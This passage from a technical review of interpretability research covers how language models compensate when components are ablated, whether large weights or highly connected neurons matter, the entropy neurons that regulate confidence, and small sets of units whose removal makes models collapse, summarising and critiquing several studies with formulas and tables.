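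Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing on ordinary text and in single attention heads. Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and they had hoped that smaller ablations would give cleaner results. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 when it goes, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

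They measured this on a million tokens for Pythia-1B and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. Other model families showed it too. But the amount of repair varied enormously from token to token, even for one head. Later components sometimes repaired almost nothing and sometimes overcorrected, so that the model predicted the right token better without the head. An average over many texts can therefore hide cases where a component matters a lot.

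### Repair by arithmetic

Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from backup components. A head that strongly supports the right token often writes in much the same direction as other components, so removing it shrinks the residual stream. The normalisation then divides the stream by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains.

For a head in the last layer with nothing after it except the normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

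$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ is the number the model divides by in the intact run and $S'$ is the number after the ablation. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of that, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. At a ratio of 1.04 the logit would rise by 0.08, as if the head had been harmful.

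Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They treat the number as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme ratios to get a usable average. How often ablation shrinks the residual stream also depends on what replaces the head's output. On the tokens where one Pythia-160M head contributed most, zeroing it shrank the stream in every case, compared with 98.75% of cases for mean ablation and 90.66% for resampling. Researchers can prevent this kind of repair by holding the normalisation divisor at its value from the intact run.

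The rest came from later heads and MLPs, and some of it from surprisingly few neurons. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one particular head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer, restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons had been suppressing the correct token (erasure) and did so less after the ablation. The neurons that compensated varied between tokens. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens, so it would be hard to make a single list of the neurons that mask a given ablation.

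### Are the backups dormant?

The best-known backups are in the GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Three attention heads copy the right name to the output. In the preprint *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when these heads are missing.

Removing the three heads reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the combined direct contribution of eight other heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads together with these eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. To check that the backups were compensating for the loss, Gong and colleagues removed the three heads again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact run. This lowered the lead by a further 0.57 logits.

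They also prove a limit on testing components one at a time. In the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup and a useless component can have the same activations and derivatives, and zero ablation effect. No score based only on these measurements can distinguish them. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows.

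This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. Ranking heads by ablating each one alone in the intact model did so 60.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The method also passed a control in which Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, and the backups no longer stood out. Holding the normalisation fixed raised the 94.1% to 98.3%, so the change of scale had not created the signal and had in fact weakened it.

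Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that each does it only if the residual stream still indicates that the job needs doing. Backup heads would then be responding to the stream rather than to another head's failure. In support of this, when Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the stream that the main heads normally read, the backups began to copy names. On other text, the backups do this without any ablation. But heads that attend to the previous token, or that continue a repeated sequence, did not seem to have backups. Rushing and Nanda present the idea as speculation, and doubt that self-repair has any single clear mechanism.

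### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that later units always respond to the strength of an earlier neuron's signal, even in the intact model. In their account, an ablation only changes that strength and doesn't activate dormant units.

To test this they had to adjust the signal gradually. They asked the models whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differ in one detail, so that one is true and the other false. Let $a(x)$ be a neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. Then

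$$m = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x')-a(x), \qquad \lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

$m$ is the midpoint, $\Delta$ is the contrast, and $\lambda(v)$ is the dose the neuron receives when a researcher sets its activation to $v$. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, and −1 replaces it with the neuron's activation on the partner statement. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, so the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements.

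Every kind of ablation corresponds to some dose. Take a neuron whose activation is 6 on a true statement, 2 on its false partner and 4.5 on average over a reference set:

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Reference mean (4.5) | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Midpoint (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's activation | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 |

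Zeroing this neuron does not remove its signal. On the true statement it reverses the signal and doubles it, and on the false one it doubles the signal the neuron was already sending. If the two activations were 4.1 and 3.9, the doses would be −40 and +40. A researcher who zeroes a neuron across a data set is therefore giving every pair a different dose without choosing any of them. (Neuron A has no defined dose, because its contrast is zero.)

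In each model, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose on the core, the one or two units that support the verdict most. At every dose they measured what each later unit $r$ contributed. They gave $r$ the activation it would have on the partner statement, with the core's dose mirrored there, and recorded how far the right verdict's lead over the wrong one fell. For doses between −1 and +1, the contribution followed a straight line:

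$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes regardless of the core. The slope $\gamma_r$, called the unit's gain, is how strongly the core's signal affects that contribution. A unit with a positive gain passes the signal on, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay. A unit with a negative gain works against the signal and is a counterweight.

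In an ordinary ablation study, a counterweight neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B would seem to compensate for the loss. Its fitted line has a constant of −1.79 and a gain of −1.16, so it contributes −1.79 − 1.16 = −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 at dose 0, and −0.63 at dose −1. It pushes against the correct verdict at all three doses, but pushes less strongly as the core's signal fades and then reverses.

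Across four models, the core could influence 81 of the units that Ahmad and colleagues had selected. Of these, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a gain reliably different from zero. The experimenters fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½, where the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a switch, which would leave a unit's contribution flat until the signal had weakened enough and then raise it. It is weaker evidence against backups in general, because a unit that took over gradually would also produce a straight line.

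In GPT-2 small, the intervention could reach ten heads of the name-copying circuit. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. This is compatible with what Gong and colleagues found. Their backups together contributed 0.57 logits before any of the main heads were removed, and their response grew steadily as more were removed. A head that contributes more as others contribute less has a negative gain, which makes it a counterweight even if it supported the right name in the intact model.

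The claim of a single explanation goes beyond the evidence. The response levels off past a dose of −1, so the linear relationship no longer holds there, and zeroing a neuron can easily produce a dose in that range, as it does in the table. Normalisation is also a separate cause. It accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues audited, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But Ahmad and colleagues' intervention swaps in an opposite signal, which need not shrink the residual stream, whereas deleting a component usually does. They accept that studies that delete components must still control for normalisation.

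### What the connections predict

Ahmad and colleagues also found that the weights partly predict the size of a unit's gain. They calculated the cosine between the core's write vector and the later unit's read weights, which is the virtual weight between the two divided by the lengths of both vectors. They compared this with the cosines for 2,000 random readers in the same layer to see how unusual the alignment was. The alignment's rank correlation with the size of the gain was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models, and 0.73 over all 81 units.

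This supports the use of structural connectivity, because a measure taken from the weights alone predicted the result of an intervention, though not its sign. The match between a unit's read weights and the core's write vector determines how much of the signal the unit receives. Whether the unit then reinforces or opposes the verdict depends on what it writes, so two units with identical read weights can have opposite effects.

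The missing sign matters a lot for a hub. Suppose a neuron adds 3 directly to the correct logit and connects strongly to ten later neurons. If each of them subtracts 0.2 in response, the total effect is 3 − 2 = 1. If each adds 0.2, it is 3 + 2 = 5. A neuron with a direct effect of 2 and no connections to later neurons has a total effect of 2, which is more than the hub's in the first case and less in the second. Strong outgoing connections give reason to expect that removing a neuron will change a lot downstream, but not that the model will perform worse.

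High functional connectivity can even be a sign that a neuron is dispensable, because if its activity closely follows that of many others, they may well be able to replace it. B and D have a correlation of 1 because they are copies, which also makes each of them dispensable. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that a score based on which heads are active together identified the known backups almost as well as their own method, at 93% compared with 94.1%.

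The alignment result is also limited because alignment predicted how much a unit contributed in the intact model about as well as it predicted the gain, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.86. The two quantities overlap, since the intact contribution is the constant plus the gain. Leaving the intact run out of the fits barely changed the alignment result (0.43 to 0.83), but the two quantities still overlap.

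The evidence also comes from a single task with a one-word answer, plus one circuit in GPT-2 small. The alignment figures come only from the true-or-false task. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units for their readable labels. Counterweights outnumber relays among these units by more than three to one, but the ratio could be quite different among neurons without such labels. Alignment also describes a pair of units, and nobody in this work added up a neuron's connections to test whether the total predicts how well the model compensates for its loss.

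### Testing for a hidden loss

Before concluding that a hub is unimportant, a researcher can test whether other neurons compensate for its loss. The researcher can remove several neurons together and compare the joint damage with the sum of their separate effects, although very small single-neuron effects don't add up reliably. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 100 hubs form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Gong and colleagues use a method that requires fewer tests. They ablate each remaining candidate, or group of candidates if single-neuron effects are too small to measure, both with the hubs intact and with the whole hub set removed. The neurons most correlated with the hubs are sensible candidates to start with.

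If ablating a neuron has a large direct effect but a small total effect, later components are offsetting the loss. Holding the normalisation at its value from the intact model shows how much of the offset comes from a change of scale. Holding later layers at their intact outputs, one at a time, shows which layers account for the rest. A small direct effect does not rule out such offsetting, because an early neuron may act entirely through later layers.

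Testing several doses can reveal effects that a single ablation misses. Ordinary text has no matched partners, so the researcher can instead keep a neuron's mean $\mu$ and scale its deviation $\delta(x)$ from that mean:

$$a_s(x) = \mu + s\,\delta(x), \qquad s = 1,\ 0.75,\ 0.5,\ 0.25,\ 0$$

In the original toy network, where B has no copy, this moves the outputs for the two classes steadily closer, from 8 and 11 to 9.5 and 9.5. Accuracy stays at 100% until $s$ falls to one third, then drops to 50%. The network's reliance on B is visible in the raw outputs well before accuracy drops, which is another reason to record log-probabilities. A backup that can make up only a limited loss would also keep accuracy flat before a drop, but the log-probabilities would show the same pattern.

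These tests don't retrain the model, so they measure what it loses at inference with all its other weights fixed. After further training, the remaining neurons might take over the work of the removed ones, which is why some studies that remove large weights retrain the model before judging the damage. In the toy network, training could make up for the loss of A just by lowering the threshold, but after the loss of B, another neuron would have to learn to tell the classes apart. Ghorbani and Zou did not retrain because doing so for every subset of neurons would have taken too much computation. Retraining for only one set of hubs and a few matched control sets would take much less.

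## Whether large weights mark important parts

Weight decay gives a reason to expect strongly connected neurons to matter. Developers usually train language models with it, and it shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight can stay large only if learning from the training examples keeps increasing it, so a large weight presumably helps the model predict those examples. Engineers rely on much the same idea when they compress networks by deleting the smallest weights first.

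In the preprint *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether neurons with larger weights matter more in small digit classifiers with one hidden layer. They averaged the absolute values of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. All the neurons in such a layer have the same number of connections, so this ranks them exactly as node strength would. They compared these averages with the neurons' Shapley values for accuracy. When training put no penalty on the weights, the two were almost uncorrelated in networks of about 50 hidden neurons, just enough for the task, but the correlation rose in larger networks. With a penalty on the absolute size of weights, the correlation was high in networks of every size.

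How well node strength predicts importance therefore depends on how the network learned its weights. Language models are trained with weight decay, which works much like a penalty on squared weights, but a digit classifier is very different from a transformer, so the result may not carry over. The argument also covers only the weights that training adjusts directly. In a transformer, the connection between two components is a product of such weights, and weight decay doesn't act directly on the product.

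### Large connections that do harm

Turner, Wu and Batson, of the AI company Anthropic, measured the effects of these products in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). They trained a one-layer transformer on English text and computer code. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, its MLP has 1,024 neurons, and its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. They left out normalisation, so every direct path through the model is a plain product of matrices.

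MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes their connections hard to interpret. So Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLP using 4,096 features, most of which respond to something more specific. They then multiplied weights together to get the virtual weights between tokens, positions in the text, features and output logits, including those through attention heads. This turned the model's 2.9 million weights into 331 million virtual weights.

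This expansion produces bad connections. The direct connections from every token to every output logit form a table with 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, entries. The whole table comes from two matrices of about a million weights each, so training can't set every entry separately, and correcting one entry shifts many others. Some entries end up large even though they don't help the model. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

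They scored each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the connection changes the model's output distribution, and helpfulness is how much the average loss rises when they ablate it. For a virtual weight $w$ that leads to the logit of token $j$, the formulas are

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\right) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\right]$$

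Here $s$ is the source's activation, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if $j$ is the actual next token and 0 otherwise. The first formula approximates the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the connection.

Two invented connections show how the scores can disagree with size. In both, the source has an activation of 1 whenever it is active:

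| Virtual weight | Probability of the target token | How often the target comes next | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | never | 0.0045 | −0.00095 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 30% of the time | 0.105 | 0.090 |

The larger connection is 23 times less effective and slightly harmful. Tripling the weight raises effectiveness ninefold, but that can't make up for a target that already has a very low probability under the model.

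Turner and colleagues found a real case like this in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which appears in capitalized paper titles in the training data. After "IN", the model should predict "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the outputs leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this connection has makes the prediction worse. It does little damage because other paths through the model make "utions" very improbable, which lowers the connection's effectiveness to about a thousandth of that of the most effective connections from "IN". The two most effective connections lead to "T" and then "E", both sensible continuations in capitals.

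The size of a direct connection from "IN" to an output is only weakly related to its effectiveness. The median virtual weight is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is about 1/10,000 of the highest. Node strength adds up absolute sizes, so it would count a typical connection from "IN" about a third as much as the largest one, even though the typical connection does almost nothing. A unit could therefore have a high node strength mostly because of connections that the model hardly uses.

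Large virtual weights are sometimes informative. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens in Latin script, such as " European". The large positive weights are very helpful, and re-sorting them by effectiveness hardly changes the list. By contrast, another feature responds mainly to the ends of French words, but its largest weights connect it to tokens in Arabic script, and those weights are ineffective and harmful.

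A third feature, which is active on line breaks in code, shows how two large connections can cancel. Its largest positive incoming weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through the attention heads with nearly the opposite effect, so the two inputs add up to a roughly constant number. The connections that matter most come directly from the tokens. The feature's strongest negative weights come from blank-space tokens and stop it from being strongly active on them. The weight from the line-break token is also among the most effective, although it is small, like many of the other positive weights.

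Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 virtual weights on a billion tokens to find out how common such cases are. They found both helpful and harmful weights across the whole range of sizes. Effectiveness separated the two better than size did. Moderately effective weights included both kinds, but the most effective were all helpful. In each family of connections, the most effective weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

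They also removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The intact model's loss was 3.38 nats (the unit of a loss calculated with natural logarithms), compared with 8.32 for guessing at random among all tokens. Removing 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more at every stage. Even with 85% removed, about 50 million virtual weights would remain, 17 times the number of weights in the original transformer.

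In this model, the size of a connection is a poor guide to its importance. It is less clear whether this holds for a neuron's total connectivity. Turner and colleagues removed connections between tokens, features and outputs, not whole neurons, and deleting a single virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the model's own weights. Their model is also tiny, and they trained it without weight decay. In larger models, Ahmad and colleagues found that the alignment between two units' weights partly predicts how strongly one responds to the other, so virtual weights are still informative. Effectiveness predicts more, but it isn't a structural measure because calculating it requires the activations and output probabilities on real text.

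### Single weights in image classifiers

Large weights that training sets directly might be more reliable than large products. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) examined such weights in three convolutional networks, LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The paper uses "neuron" to mean a single weight. Zeroing a weight removes one connection, but the unit it belongs to keeps working, so the results are not about neurons in the usual sense, as Chen and colleagues state.

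In the first experiment, they ranked the weights by absolute size and again by how much accuracy fell when they zeroed each one alone. At most, slightly over 25% of the weights in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other. Two unrelated rankings would share 10%, so large weights were more likely than others to be important, but most of the important weights were not among the largest tenth.

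Noise could explain much of this low overlap. The test sets contained 6,000 images each, so one changed answer moves accuracy by 0.017 percentage points, and zeroing one weight among millions will often change no answers. A ranking based on such small differences would disagree with any other ranking. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is most reliable for LeNet-5, the smallest network. The overlaps they report for the lower tenths are harder to use. Their formula, applied to all ten intervals, has to give values that average 1, yet none of the reported values is much above 0.25, so they must have calculated them in some other way. This problem doesn't affect the top tenth, where the formula is just the shared fraction.

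Their second experiment avoids the noise by changing a tenth of the weights at a time, grouped by size. They added the same constant to every weight in one tenth of ResNet-18 and tested the network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Accuracy fell by 45 percentage points for the largest tenth, 15 for the next and 10 for the third, and the drops kept shrinking, to 1 point for the smallest tenth. Changing a random tenth lowered accuracy by 6 points. Sensitivity therefore rose steadily with weight size, although Chen and colleagues present their study as evidence against such a relationship. On the other data set, Mini-ImageNet, the pattern was irregular. Those results are doubtful because some of the reported drops exceed 70 points, while the preprint elsewhere implies that the intact networks were right only about 40% of the time.

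A network can also be sensitive to changes in weights it doesn't need, so the third experiment removed the weights. Chen and colleagues grouped the weights by size, zeroed one tenth at a time, kept those weights at zero and retrained the rest of the network for 20 epochs. The networks recovered from the loss of any tenth except the one with the largest weights. When the researchers divided that tenth into narrower bands, most of the lasting damage to the two ResNets came from removing a band around the top 0.1%, and the networks could learn to do without the other large weights.

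The severity of the lasting damage is uncertain. The preprint's summary reports a loss of 10–20%, but its results section says the ResNets' accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to chance level and stayed there. Neither result includes an estimate of variation between runs. The experiment also doesn't control for layer. It ranks weights across the whole network, and some layers typically have larger weights than others, so the top 0.1% may be concentrated in a few layers that would be hard to replace whatever the size of their weights. Repeating the experiment with random weights from the same layers would show whether the damage depends on the size of the weights or only on their layer.

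### Neurons that control confidence

Large weights can also belong to a neuron whose importance depends on what the researcher measures. Interpretability researchers had noticed neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 with unusually long write vectors that seemed to favour no token over any other. They called them entropy neurons, after the entropy of the output distribution, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it is confident. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out how these neurons operate in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). They began by reasoning that, because weight decay penalises large weights, training would be unlikely to keep these if they did nothing.

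In GPT-2 small, the final matrix turns a 768-dimensional residual stream into logits, but about a dozen directions in the stream have almost no effect on them. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively along these directions, which makes the stream longer with almost no direct effect on the logits. The final normalisation then divides the whole stream by a larger number, so all the logits move closer together.

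For example, suppose the stream has length 3 without the neuron, and two candidate tokens get logits of 4 and 2. The first token's probability is 0.88. The neuron then adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to the stream, along a direction that the final matrix maps to zero. The stream's length becomes $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. After normalisation, the original contents of the stream are 3/5 as large as before, so the logits are 2.4 and 1.2. The first token is still the more likely of the two, but its probability falls to 0.77.

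If a researcher removes this neuron, its apparent importance depends on the measure:

| Measure | Effect of removing the neuron |
|---|---|
| Most probable token | none |
| Probability of that token | rises from 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Loss when that token is correct | falls by 0.14 |
| Loss when the other token is correct | rises by 0.66 |
| Average loss if the model is right 83% of the time | almost none |
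| Logits, with the normalisation divisor held at its old value | none |

An accuracy test would make the neuron look useless. Average loss could make it look useful, harmful or neither, depending on how often the model is right. Only a measure of confidence detects its effect on every input.

Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small and 100 random neurons from the same layer, using 25,600 tokens of ordinary web text. They measured how much each ablation changed the loss at each token, in either direction, and then repeated the measurement with the normalisation divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it removed much of the effect for the entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it.

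The measure doesn't show that the entropy neurons are causally necessary, because it counts improvements as well as harm. The strongest of the six slightly raises the loss when GPT-2 is right and prevents very large losses when GPT-2 is confidently wrong, so it works like a hedge. Its effect is greatest on repeated text, where the model becomes very sure of the next token. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first time the text appeared, the entropy of the predictions during the repetition fell by up to 70%.

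Whether an entropy neuron counts as a hub also depends on the connectivity measure. It is a hub by write norm but barely connected by its virtual weights to the logits, and it has no later neurons to connect to because it is in the last layer. The neuron acts through the normalisation, which virtual weights leave out. Holding the normalisation fixed, a sensible way to rule out one kind of self-repair, would therefore hide almost everything the neuron does.

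Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several other model families, including the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Later work suggests that these neurons' large weights don't prove they are useful. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, a 2025 preprint, describes versions of GPT-2 that researchers fine-tuned to work without normalisation. The same neurons kept their long write vectors and still had little direct effect on the logits, even though they had lost the mechanism by which they controlled confidence. Further training might eventually have shrunk the vectors, but in those models a large norm reflected what the neuron used to do.

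Entropy neurons don't account for every difference in confidence either. The preprint *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the additional training that turns them into assistants. It identified entropy neurons by taking the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest norms and keeping the ten with the least direct effect on the logits. The two versions of a model had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, so these neurons couldn't explain why the versions differed in confidence. Because Stolfo and colleagues had found that heads which continue repeated text affect entropy neurons, another preprint, *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), investigates whether these neurons also influence how much a model copies from its prompt.

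### Models with very few connections

If most connections in an ordinary model are interference, one remedy is to train a model with very few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. Size therefore determines which connections exist, and the model can adapt to that rule during training, which it can't do if a researcher only ranks the weights afterwards.

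For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, researchers searched for the smallest set of components that could do the task while everything else stayed at its mean activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse model than in an ordinary model with the same loss on general text. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an automated method produced descriptions of when a weight matters that were confirmed on new data for 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and 5–9% in two ordinary ones.

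Even in a sparse model, a component's number of connections is a poor indicator of its role in a given task. In the circuit that determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the task uses only nine of them. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

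A more basic objection is that the circuits may not show how the original model works. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments and again got small circuits that looked easy to interpret. But the same search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 components were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with around 10 for choosing the right pronoun. The original model doesn't do this, so the search must have built the behaviour from parts that normally do something else. Some components also changed roles, including one that responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the reduced one.

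This can happen because the search chooses which components to ablate. Among thousands of components, it can find a combination whose removal causes errors that happen to cancel. A test of hubs is much less prone to this problem if the researcher ranks the neurons before ablating any. Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than mean ablation in nearly every comparison, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. A smaller circuit therefore doesn't prove that the search has found the components the model relies on.

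### The missing test

No published study appears to have ranked the MLP neurons of a language model by weight norm or node strength, zeroed the highest, and compared the damage with the damage from zeroing matched neurons. Stolfo and colleagues ran a similar test, but they chose neurons that combine a large norm with a small direct effect, looked only at the last layer, and used mean ablation. Neurons with a large norm and a large direct effect might behave quite differently.

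The closest thing to such a test is a control experiment in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*. Removing the units the experimenters selected made models collapse, but removing units with large weight norms did not. So a group of units isn't indispensable just because its weight norms are large. However, the units included attention outputs as well as MLP neurons, so the control didn't test neurons alone. A model can also get considerably worse without collapsing, so the high-norm units may still matter more than average.

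The missing ablation experiment, with controls matched on layer and activation size, would not be difficult to run. Its results would need to include entropy as well as loss and accuracy, with the last layer reported separately. Otherwise, a few entropy neurons could make the most highly connected neurons look unimportant on one measure and vital on another.

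## Neurons whose removal breaks the model

Researchers can also start with units that a model clearly depends on and check how connected they are. Several studies have found tiny sets of units whose removal leaves a language model unable to finish a sentence. Most of these studies did not measure connectivity, and many of their units are not neurons in the sense used so far.

### Three units in a 72-billion-parameter model

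Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 conference, searched 21 models for the smallest set of units whose removal breaks the model. They fed each model a 30-token passage, added random noise to its embeddings 100 times, and recorded how much each unit's activation changed:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|A_s^{\text{clean}} - A_{i,s}^{\text{noisy}}\right|$$

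Here $A_s$ is the activation of unit $s$ and $K$ is 100. They then zeroed the most sensitive unit and kept adding the next most sensitive to the zeroed set until the model's perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold.

Removing three units from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.2 to 22,400 and reduced its score on all seven benchmarks to zero. Breaking the other models took between 3 and 45 units. In their summary, Qin and colleagues describe a 72-billion-parameter model whose perplexity rises by up to 20 orders of magnitude, but the result of that size comes from Gemma-7B. The rise in the 72-billion-parameter model is a little over three orders of magnitude.

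The collapse is expected, because the search continues until the model collapses. It is surprising that so few units are needed and that the choice of units hardly depends on the passage. In one 70-billion-parameter model, the search found the same three units with 16 passages in five languages. Removing units found in one version of a model also broke other versions with different training.

Qin and colleagues define a neuron only as an index within a layer. They count over 1.1 billion neurons in the 72-billion-parameter model, which has only about 2.4 million MLP neurons (80 layers of 29,568), and they don't explain the count. Most of the critical units are in the down-projection, the matrix that holds the write weights, and appear to be its outputs. If so, zeroing one removes a coordinate of the MLP's output rather than a neuron.

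The paper does test real MLP neurons, as a control. Qin and colleagues zeroed outputs of the two matrices that hold the read weights, the up-projection and the gate projection. A gated neuron multiplies its up-projection output by the Swish of its gate output. Swish of zero is zero, so zeroing either output makes the neuron's output zero.

| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
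|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 18.2 | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| 10 random neurons zeroed | 18.2 | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| 10 most noise-sensitive neurons zeroed | 40.3 | 73.6 | 16.5 |
| 3 or 4 critical units zeroed | 1,730,000 | 1,590,000 | 387,000 |

Qin and colleagues call the damage in the third row mild. But zeroing ten neurons in Llama-3.2-1B quadrupled its perplexity, which means that the loss rose by 1.4, while ten random neurons made no difference. These neurons are important even though the model survives without them. (An appendix gives the numbers in the third row again as the result of zeroing random gate outputs. That label is probably a mistake, because zeroing random up-projection outputs silences neurons in the same way and did almost nothing.)

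In three models of about 70 billion parameters, the other controls were random units and units ranked by activation size or by gradient. Zeroing up to 1,000 of these raised perplexity far less than zeroing the critical set. Qin and colleagues did not match the controls to the critical units by layer or measure how connected the critical units are.

### Any one of the four is enough

In two models, Qin and colleagues zeroed every combination of the four critical units. Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of 17.9 when intact, at most 18.5 with one unit zeroed, at most 19.7 with two, between 22.7 and 24.9 with three, and 1.59 million with all four. The 3-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern, although zeroing one set of three more than doubled its perplexity.

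The model keeps working as long as any one of the four units remains, like the toy network with B and its copy D. This suggests that the units are closer to redundant than interdependent, although Qin and colleagues conclude that they form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others. If each unit needed the other three, removing one would break the circuit. A study that ablated one unit at a time would have missed all four.

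Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that guessed evenly among them would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Without its four critical units, Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity is more than ten times higher than that, which means the ablated model confidently predicts wrong tokens. A loss of information alone can't explain this, so much of the damage must be what Li and Janson call spoofing.

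### Units that are active on every task

*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (ICML 2026) selected its "keystone neurons" by activation size, counting each row or column of any weight matrix in the attention or MLP layers as a neuron. The researchers gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a word problem in Chinese. They averaged each neuron's absolute activation over the model's response, listed the most active neurons in each matrix for each prompt, and kept those on all four lists. Then they zeroed growing shares of the neurons in this ranking.

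In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 units out of about 1.25 million reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to zero. The selection was fairly stable. When the experimenters repeated it with new prompts, the selected sets overlapped by 80% to 95% for most models.

A score of zero on a multiple-choice test is worse than guessing, so these models must have stopped giving readable answers. Qwen3-8B also scored zero on every benchmark, but it could still predict ordinary text quite well. Its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with 17.2 after zeroing random units. In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, by contrast, zeroing random units raised perplexity from 69 to 501, almost as high as the 521 for keystone units, but the model kept most of its accuracy.

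This study did include a measure of connectivity, in its control with high-norm units. Zeroing as many of these as there are keystone units did not make the models collapse, but it did considerable damage:

| Units zeroed | Llama-3.1-8B: knowledge / mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B: knowledge / mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% / 49.6% | 75.7% / 74.8% |
| Random | 70.6% / 48.6% | 74.5% / 68.8% |
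| Largest weight norms | 67.6% / 29.5% | 45.2% / 10.8% |
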